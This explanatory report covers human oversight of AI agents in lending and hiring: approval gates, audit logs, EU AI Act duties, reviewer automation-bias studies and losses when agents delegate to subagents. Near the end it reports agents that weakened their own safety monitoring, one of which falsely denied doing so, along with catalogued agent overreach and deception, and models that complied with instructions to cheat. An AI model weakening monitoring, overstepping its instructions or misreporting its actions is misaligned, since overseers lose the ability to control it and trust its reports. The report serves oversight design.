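An approval should cover the specific action the officer examined. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes a run that pauses when a tool call needs approval and returns a list of pending requests. By default, each approval covers one call, but a developer can offer an "always approve" option that lasts for the rest of the run. If one run handled 50 applications, using that option for the letter tool would release all the remaining letters without the officer reading them.

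An approval should lapse when the data behind the action changes, even if the action itself stays the same. An officer might approve a refusal letter, for example, five minutes before the applicant uploads a corrected payslip. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a similar situation with simulated bank accounts and the agent framework Agno. They approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software still made the transfer in all four approved tests for each model. When they withdrew an approval in a later message, the software carried out the approved transfer before processing the message.

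*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that the approver sign the exact action after the device verifies who they are. Others could check the signature without relying on the company that runs the agent. This would give a regulator better evidence than an entry in the lender's own database, but it would not show whether the officer had read the file.

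### Expiry and unanswered requests

Current products can keep an approval request open for a long time. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, offers one gate that can wait for months and another that expires at a time the developer sets. AG-UI is a protocol between agents and user interfaces, and its *Interrupts* page says that a pause ends the run and a new run carries the person's answer. The software then has to match that answer to the right request.

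A long wait is convenient for the officer, but a credit score from January may be wrong by April, and the lender may have changed its agent in the meantime. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with a paused task so that the matching version of the code can resume it. This keeps the software compatible but does not update the score, so the lender should set an expiry date for the paused task and have the agent fetch fresh data before asking for approval again.

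If nobody answers an approval request, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests sending a reminder, proceeding with a safe default or stopping gracefully. When the request concerns a loan, neither granting nor refusing it is a safe default. Leaving the application pending is better, provided that the lender tells the applicant and sends the request to another officer. The applicant may still need the money by a certain date, so the lender needs enough staff to answer requests in time.

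An AI approver can also fail to reach a decision, in which case Microsoft's preview moves the request to the next stage. That works well if a person is next. But in Microsoft's expense example, the AI check is followed by a condition that automatically approves amounts of $5,000 or less. Together, these rules could approve a $4,000 expense that neither a person nor the AI system had decided on. A lender with a similar process should write the condition so that it also requires the AI stage's approval.

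### Limits that carry over to subagents

The lender's orchestrator may hand the document checks to a subagent with its own tools. If the gate applies only to the orchestrator, the subagent could email the applicant's employer without anyone's approval.

OpenAI's toolkit covers this case within a single run. Approval requests from a nested agent appear in the outer run, where the same officer can answer them. The developer can require approval both for calling the nested agent and for each tool it uses. These decisions are separate because permission to check documents should not imply permission to contact an employer.

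This arrangement depends on both agents running in the same system. If another company operates the subagent, the lender's software cannot pause that company's tool calls. The lender can still limit the data it sends, require certain approvals by contract, and hold the result before using it.

### Logs that link the approval to the result

A record of approvals is of little use if it doesn't show what happened next. In August 2026, the developers of TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, found that their software could also lose the approval itself. According to *ADR-132* (2026), a record of a design decision, the program logged a warning if it failed to store an approval and then carried on, so it could run a destructive tool call without any record of who had approved it. The developers decided that approvals should fail closed, meaning that a call is blocked if its approval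 can't be stored.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether the agent had done what the person decided. They gave three language models 100 simulated retail cases each and ran every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions but left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished. Some of these failures were clear mistakes, such as confusing two addresses. In at least one case, the model had reason to ask again because it had found a price difference.

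The surrounding software caused larger failures. In one set of tests, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, stored every approval but lost 336 of 672 approved actions because it did not requeue them after a pause. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 were completed. If this happened at the lender, an officer could overturn a refusal and the applicant would never receive the new offer.

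Deng and colleagues also examined public templates for n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. In four of 59 comparable workflows, the software carried out the protected action after a person clicked "reject". Three never checked the answer. The fourth followed the correct branch for rejections but wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would have passed an inspection that only checked whether a gate existed. The researchers chose cases to expose faults, so the results do not show how common such failures are.

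For each application, the lender's log should therefore link the draft, the documents the officer saw, the officer's decision and the letter sent. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping an approved action on a list of unfinished work until there is evidence of its effect. Before launch, the lender can approve and reject the same fictitious application and compare the results.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

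*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that gates and monitoring are not enough for agents, partly because a review of general patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. The paper proposes that people also oversee agents beforehand, through a written "normative agenda" that they revise after examining what the agent did.

The agenda has four kinds of content, which the lender could fill in as follows:

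- Purposes: decide applications within two days and lend only to people who can repay.
- Authorisation boundaries: use two named bureaus, and do not draw conclusions about health from bank statements.
- Considerations: do not treat a short credit history as a bad one, especially for people who recently moved to the country.
- Escalation triggers: call an officer if income documents conflict or if refusals suddenly increase.

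Like ordinary gates, the escalation triggers determine when the agent must stop. The agenda differs from a list of permissions because it includes considerations, which are reasons the agent has to weigh. People can revise these considerations when a case reveals an omission.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's appointments. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. She realizes only from the pattern that she should have written down her commitment to them. Similarly, the lender might discover that its agent asks mostly recent immigrants for guarantors, even though each request is defensible alone.

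For this to work, the technology must let people express the agenda as reasons, compare the agent's behaviour with it, and change it reliably. Baum and colleagues map these requirements onto Article 14(4) of the AI Act:

| Requirement | Part of Article 14(4) |
|---|---|
| People can compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda | (a), understanding and monitoring the system |
| People can express the agenda as reasons | (c), interpreting the output correctly |
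| People can revise the agenda, and containment measures enforce it | (d) and (e), overriding the output and stopping the system |

The mapping is closest for point (a). It is looser for point (c), because an officer cannot learn what a score of 540 means from a well-written lending policy. The mapping also omits point (b), on awareness of automation bias, which remains a problem when people review the agent's record. So the agenda can support compliance with Article 14, but the lender would still need other measures.

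It is also unclear who must write the agenda. Baum and colleagues assume this falls mainly to the deployer under Article 26, but providers, who have the design duty, could supply a default agenda and escalation mechanisms. It is an open question whether a deployer that writes its own agenda could be making a substantial modification and so become the provider under Article 25. If so, a lender that bought its agent could take on a provider's duties by writing an agenda for overseeing it.

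Baum and colleagues separate this legal question from a moral one. They argue that the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation for harm within their role, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Owing an explanation does not make the person blameworthy or settle who pays compensation. Their account covers only a single person supervising agents. It would need further work to cover institutions or several agents acting together, and the lender's system involves both.

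They acknowledge that documented agendas and inspections could become "oversight theatre", with complete records but no effect on the agent. The work also takes considerable time, which employers may not provide. They conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses if the technology cannot meet the requirements, and they consider current systems unlikely to meet them. The standard is demanding, but a lender could come closer to it with an agent that has few tools and fixed limits.

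### Can an AI approver replace the people the law names?

The AI Act reserves the role of overseer for "natural persons", as *Regulating AI Agents* notes. A company therefore cannot assign that role to a second model, however accurate the model is.

The lender can still use that model as part of its oversight, because the Act does not require a person to approve every loan. For example, the model could check 1,000 drafts and refer 50 to trained officers, who would examine those, sample the others, monitor the error rate and stop the system if necessary. This could plausibly satisfy Article 14 if the officers have the time, information and authority to intervene. It probably could not if they only receive a monthly report that the model is working.

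*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper on anticipatory oversight, supports judging oversight by its effect. It argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that well-designed supervision of a running system may protect people better. This is a good reason to count an effective AI check in the lender's favour under Article 14, especially if the alternative is an officer who clicks "approve" 12,000 times.

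The argument does not help with Article 22 of the GDPR. If one model drafts a refusal and another approves it, the decision is still solely automated, so refusals among the 950 drafts that the model does not refer are allowed only under one of the article's exceptions. The second model also cannot provide the human intervention that applicants may then request.

The lender's log should therefore record whether a person or a model approved each draft. If the log marks both kinds of approval only as "approved", the lender cannot show which refusals a person examined.

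## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but they miss many and add some of their own. In two experiments on lending and hiring, people's choices shifted towards the preferences of a biased AI system. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better, making an AI system's selection of candidates more balanced between women and men. Reviewers tend to miss errors that leave no visible sign, such as the shift allowance that the lender's agent left out.

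### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job.

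The applicants were real people who had already done two tasks. They had added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to pay back to a lender. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and they paid the professionals according to the performance of one applicant they had chosen.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

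Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair model showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a model's advice, rather than automation bias.

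The Commission's own summaries of this result differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both can be true, because a model that sways only a few decisions in every hundred can still change which group is favored, even if most reviewers feel that they decide independently.

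### Choosing candidates from a biased list

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington and Indiana University, found that people agreed with the AI much more closely. In the online experiment, 528 people in the United States read CVs and chose three of five men to interview, with four minutes per job. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations.

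Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got the majority in 1,526 such choices. For high-status jobs, white candidates got the majority 49 per cent of the time when participants saw no recommendations. The figure was 90 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9 per cent when it recommended only candidates from the other group.

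Milder bias had a proportionate effect. When the AI favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, a rate based on real language models, participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

The experiment tests a common arrangement. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. But the participants were not recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation to choose between them without picking a worse candidate. The JRC's professionals had money at stake and were warned about bias, which may partly explain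 why they followed the advice less.

The design also shows why discrimination is hard to catch one case at a time. Choosing two white candidates from three equally good candidates is not an error in itself. A recruiter who reviews a single shortlist cannot see the bias, because it appears only when many choices are compared.

### Recruiters who improved the AI's selection

Data from real recruitment are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. A model recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check or skip this list, and could then search the CV database themselves. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

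Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched alone reached 0.813. In the 37,070 vacancies where they checked it, the results were as follows:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top picks | 0.710 |
| Those the recruiters contacted from the model's list | 0.791 |
| Those they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |
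| All candidates contacted | 0.854 |

By reviewing the list, recruiters closed more than a quarter of the gap between the model's picks and parity. Their own searches helped more. Recruiters can't search this way if a screening model hides the applicants it rejects.

Recruiters chose which lists to check, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the advantage over searching alone. The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters found the best candidates. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that people reproduce an AI system's bias.

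### Why reviewers accept a wrong answer

Several conditions encourage automation bias, and a loan officer's review can easily combine them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its work less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant. Repeated success also reduced checking. One user examined the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

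Reviewers may also lack the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file containing raw invoice rows. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. Participants who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55 per cent of the requests that broke the user's instructions. A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary is in a similar position.

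The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the software approved the action automatically, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them.

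A default answer makes agreement easier. If the agent has already drafted a refusal, the officer starts by looking for a reason to change it instead of asking what the decision should be. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before they form their own.

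An officer may also face no consequences for agreeing with the agent. One who overrides it and grants a loan may have to explain a later default, but one who confirms a wrongful refusal will probably never hear about it, because the applicant borrows elsewhere. In follow-up interviews, the JRC's professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines.

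Reviewers may not notice when they are being careless. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

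Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between feeling attentive, behaving attentively and finding the problem. The missing shift allowance is a hidden defect because nothing in the agent's summary reveals it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest set of field data concerns Claude Code, a coding agent whose permission prompts Anthropic has largely replaced with a classifier. According to Anthropic, users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people object more readily when they see a whole proposal, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains an error.

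Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

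Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the software required manual approval by default. Part of the shift away from manual approval may therefore reflect a preference users already had. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so the interruptions may mean that experienced users moved from checking actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures do not show whether users stopped the right actions.

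Approval counts also omit work that people do earlier. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) configured agents to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans with them before any work began.

People outside the software industry face similar difficulties. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60 per cent of these unrequested actions.

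Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but the share they blocked of actions that exceeded the request was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about such an action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Reducing the number of prompts, the usual remedy for approval fatigue, did not make people more careful here. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Participants reported feeling in control whichever design they used.

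### What an approval rate can and cannot show

A reviewer who approves 97 per cent of an agent's proposals may be careless, or may be correctly reviewing an agent that is right 97 per cent of the time. Three other measurements are better indicators of the quality of review.

The lender can plant errors by inserting fictitious applications with known mistakes, then count how many the officers find. Anthropic ran a similar test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

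This result is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97 per cent approval rate, because everyone who approved the command made a mistake. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and might have been more careful at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product.

An officer who releases a file after eight seconds cannot have compared the payslip with the bank statements. A longer time doesn't prove that the officer compared them, since a file can stay open while the officer does something else. The lender learns more if it records which documents the officer opened as well as the time spent on each case.

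Comparing how often reviewers override an agent with how often it is wrong puts an upper limit on the share of errors they catch. Suppose an independent review of a random sample shows that 5 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong, while officers change only 0.5 per cent. Even if every change corrects an error, the officers catch at most one error in ten.

Both planted errors and independent reviews require agreement on the right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of coding agents as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In credit decisions, everyone can agree that the agent left out a €400 allowance, but experienced officers may disagree about how much a short credit history should count. The lender can use planted files to test whether reviewers catch factual errors, and have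 several officers independently assess the cases that depend on judgement.

### A review that removes one error in 1,000

Overrides can be mistakes too. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of those but also wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct decisions:

| | Agent was wrong (50) | Agent was right (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes the decision | 20 errors corrected | 19 new errors |
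| Reviewer leaves it alone | 30 errors remain | 931 correct decisions |

The reviewer missed 30 of the agent's errors and introduced 19 new ones, leaving 49 wrong decisions, one fewer than before the review. The reviewer intervened 39 times and found 40 per cent of the agent's errors, which might look respectable in an audit, but the lender paid for 100 hours of work, at six minutes per file, to reduce the total by one error.

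More generally, let p be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × p > f × (1 − p).

In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so the review barely helps. If a better agent is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, then out of 1,000 cases the same reviewer corrects 8 of its 20 errors and wrongly reverses about 20 of its 980 correct decisions. That leaves about 32 errors instead of 20, so the review makes the results worse. A lender therefore needs to measure its reviewers again whenever the agent changes substantially.

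Counting errors gives them all equal weight, which may be wrong. If the 20 corrections reverse wrongful refusals and the 19 new errors are approvals of small loans that most borrowers repay anyway, the review may be worthwhile. But it is harmful if the reviewer mainly reverses correct approvals for applicants of one nationality, even though the total number of errors falls by one.

### What has improved review in experiments

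Giving reviewers more information had the largest effect among the changes below, but the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Change | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the user's instructions, the exact action and a full log | Approvals of forbidden requests fell from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent (Hossain and colleagues) | 20 people per group |
| Replacing the log with a linked account of the action's combined effect | A further fall to 24.2 per cent in the same experiment | The difference could be due to chance |
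| Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates | Choices against racial stereotypes rose by about 13 per cent (Wilson and colleagues) | No individual comparison was statistically significant |
| Removing gender and nationality from the model | Gender bias disappeared, nationality bias did not (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Changes the AI system, not the reviewer |

Hossain's participants took longer when they had better information. Their median time was 16 seconds with the short description, 33 with the linked account and 39 with the full log. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests with the linked account (86 per cent) than with the short description (92 per cent).

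That side effect matters when errors are rare. Half the requests in the experiment broke the user's instructions. If only 50 in 1,000 did, reviewers with the same error rates would make about 107 mistakes with the short description and about 147 with the linked account, because they would see many more harmless requests that they could wrongly reject. People would probably reject fewer requests if they saw few bad ones, and wrongly blocking an email usually does less harm than leaking data. Even so, a lender should test a new review screen with a realistic share of errors.

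*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies of people checking an agent's record of its actions, including one with 12 employees of a large technology firm. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an interface designed for finding errors raised participants' confidence more than it raised their accuracy.

Reviewers might anchor less on the AI's answer if they made their own judgment before seeing it. A loan officer could read the payslip, enter an income and make a provisional decision before the agent's draft appears. Software could then highlight the difference between the officer's €2,600 and the agent's €2,200. Mitchell and colleagues report the anchoring effect without giving its size, so the lender would have to test how much this procedure helps. The procedure would also give up much of the time the agent saves.

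The Jobindex data complicate the advice a little, because recruiters who looked at the model's list and then searched for themselves found a more balanced set of candidates than those who only searched. This is consistent with the evidence on anchoring, since the recruiters were looking for additional people rather than deciding whether to confirm a single answer. It suggests that seeing an AI system's output early is less harmful when the reviewer still has substantial work to do.

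### Can oversight rules legitimise a bad system?

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, anticipated much of this evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies create a false sense of security that legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms, and they let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

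Frequent overrides would not refute this argument, since people can override an algorithm often without improving the decisions, as the reviewer with 39 interventions did. Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

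HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. An applicant who has just moved to the country may be one such case, because a scoring model has little data on her. But even when a case needs judgement, a loan officer with 90 seconds per file may not exercise it.

Others point out that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy among the dimensions of fairness. A refused applicant may value explaining her situation to someone who has to answer for the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. This is a good argument for human review at the applicant's request, but it does little to justify having an officer click through 300 drafts without speaking to anyone.

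Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but want companies to design agents around the needs of their human supervisors. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers before they tire, and practice that preserves reviewers' professional skills. They also warn that relying on automation for a long time can erode the skills that oversight requires, so a reviewer who performs well in the first month may not after two years. These recommendations come from a position paper and still need to be tested together.

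Green's claim that people cannot perform this oversight is too broad, because the Danish recruiters achieved more when they had full CVs, a database to search and the freedom to reject the model's candidates. His demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. He wrote about government, but a private lender could meet much the same standard by testing whether its officers catch planted errors at their normal workload before it relies on their reviews. If they caught only one error in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the lender would have to change the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

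## What is lost when agents delegate to other agents?

When agents delegate to other agents, one can leave a warning about a credit score out of its summary or turn a broad instruction into an action that nobody approved. A check can also go undone because each agent leaves it to another. These losses of information, authority and responsibility need different remedies. In experiments from 2026, teams of agents often did worse than a single agent running on the same model, but most of the experiments tested software or scheduling tasks, not lending or hiring decisions.

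Suppose the lender divides its agent's work so that an orchestrator receives each application and delegates to three subagents. One reads the documents, one calls the bureau's scoring model, and one drafts the decision with a summary for the loan officer.

### A warning that has to survive four handoffs

The bureau returns a score of 540 with a warning that its scores are unreliable for people who recently became self-employed. The warning passes from the bureau to the credit subagent, then to the orchestrator, the drafting subagent and finally the loan officer. If each handoff keeps the warning with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that it reaches the officer is

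0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

About 34 of every 100 warnings would be lost, even though each handoff looks fairly reliable. For 90 per cent of the warnings to reach the officer, each handoff would have to keep about 97.4 per cent of those it receives.

The 0.9 figure is invented, and the assumption of independence often fails. If the orchestrator passes results on in a form with no field for warnings, no warnings survive, however careful the other agents are. If each summary is shorter than the last, a warning may become easier to cut at each step. If its chances of surviving the steps were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, about 30 per cent of warnings would arrive. A later agent could also reopen the bureau's original response and restore a warning that an earlier agent had dropped.

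The agents' omissions are also not independent when all the agents run on the same model. Suppose they always keep warnings about missing documents and always drop those about self-employment, which make up a tenth of the total. The first agent drops that tenth and the others keep everything they receive, so 90 per cent of all warnings arrive. That is much better than 66 per cent, but warnings about self-employment never arrive.

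Agents running on the same model can behave very similarly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided their requests between two options, and a group did best when it sent at least six requests to one and at least two to the other. When all nine agents saw the same number as a cue, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the first option, and the other seven sent it at most two. The researchers then redistributed the same numbers so that agents within a group saw different ones. The first option's overall share of requests barely changed, but nine groups now completed every job. An average over all applicants could similarly hide a group of applicants for whom every handoff fails.

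### Messages that arrive too late

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured some of these losses in settings where several people's agents share something scarce. It compared a team, in which each person had their own agent, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models, though not every model was tested in every setting.

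Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when their agents could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, the team completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible result under the computing budget, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. The gap was smaller in the code queue, where the team reached 81 per cent and the coordinator 92 per cent.

In the group orders, agents often lacked information they had been sent. In each scenario, one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its working text when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it was in their working text, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

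Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with about 46 per cent of reruns with no changes. A lender could add a similar rule to its letter service to block refusals while a message from the document subagent is unread.

Information can also arrive without changing the decision. At the clinic, patients' urgent symptoms sometimes emerged over several calls. When Opus 5's team failed to book these patients in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action in 57 per cent of cases. Likewise, the officer may read that a score is unreliable and still refuse the loan, so the 0.66 overstates how often the warning makes a difference.

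Handoffs can also add false information. In more than half of the group-order runs with Claude models, an agent made at least one claim about a person that had no basis in the information available to it. An AI judge counted these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones. For the lender's officer, a false claim is worse than a missing warning because it looks like evidence. A summary might state that the applicant "confirmed" a gap in employment when no agent had asked about it.

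A lender's subagents might not do as badly as the teams in these experiments. Each agent in the study served a different user, and the users' wishes conflicted, whereas the lender's subagents all work on one application for one company. The overall gap between team and coordinator is more relevant where agents compete, such as when 40 applicants' agents try to book ten interview slots. But the finding about late messages does apply to a loan pipeline, because a message can arrive after an agent has acted even when no one is competing.

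### From "clear the backlog" to a refusal

Suppose a manager tells the orchestrator to clear the backlog by Friday. The orchestrator tells a subagent to close incomplete applications, and the subagent sends refusals to 40 people who still had a week to supply a payslip. Each step is a plausible reading of the one before, but nobody approved the refusals. Similarly, a recruiter's request to "keep the shortlist manageable" could become an instruction to reject everyone ranked below tenth.

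The limits a lender extends to its subagents can block a forbidden tool, but they help less when a subagent misunderstands what it may use a permitted tool for. The subagent needs the letter service for its ordinary work. It may also see only the orchestrator's version of what the manager said.

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 show the same kind of misreading in real use. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One agent applied an earlier instruction to something it didn't cover. The other removed a monitoring link while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not.

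OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

In both cases, as reported, the agent misread instructions given to it directly, so an agent can mistake what it is authorized to do even when no subagent is involved. An orchestrator that rewords instructions for a subagent creates another opportunity for this mistake. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. A catalogue of failures cannot show how often agents fail, but 44 cases are too many to dismiss OpenAI's two as oddities.

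The lender can reduce this risk by stating what an instruction does not permit. An instruction such as "Clear the backlog, but don't refuse anyone whose deadline is still open" leaves less to interpret. The orchestrator should also pass on the manager's original wording with its own.

### Vague goals can suit the person who sets them

The person at the top of the chain may also prefer a vague instruction. A branch manager who earns a bonus for each loan would be unlikely to write a rule that records an income of €2,200 as €2,600. It is easier to tell the agent to "maximise approvals", and the manager never needs to know how it does so.

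Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, an article in the journal *Nature*, tested this kind of temptation. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them. How they instructed the machine made a large difference:

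| How the participant reported or delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. People who set the dial could get a dishonest report without stating a false number. But even those who had to write out each rule cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

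In another experiment, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as a manager would for an agent built on a language model. About a quarter asked for at least some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people, although in a later experiment on declaring taxable income, participants asked for slightly more from machines.

The agents' responses differed much more. When told to cheat fully, machines complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Human agents complied in only about 25 to 40 per cent, even though refusing cost them money. A loan officer may likewise refuse a manager's request to inflate an applicant's income, and a lender that replaces the officer with a subagent loses that chance of refusal.

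The compliance rates come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, so they do not describe the agents a lender would use today. The results about people are less likely to be out of date, but they come from games with stakes of a few cents and no manager, auditor or chain of agents. A banker who risks dismissal may behave differently.

Reminders to be honest reduced the machines' cheating, but how much depended on their wording and position. The most effective reminder was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the participant's own instructions. A lender could similarly have software append "never change a documented income" to every instruction its staff give. Köbis and colleagues find this result discouraging, because someone has to write such a ban for each task. They also recommend avoiding interfaces that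 let people easily claim not to know what the machine will do.

### Each agent leaves the check to another

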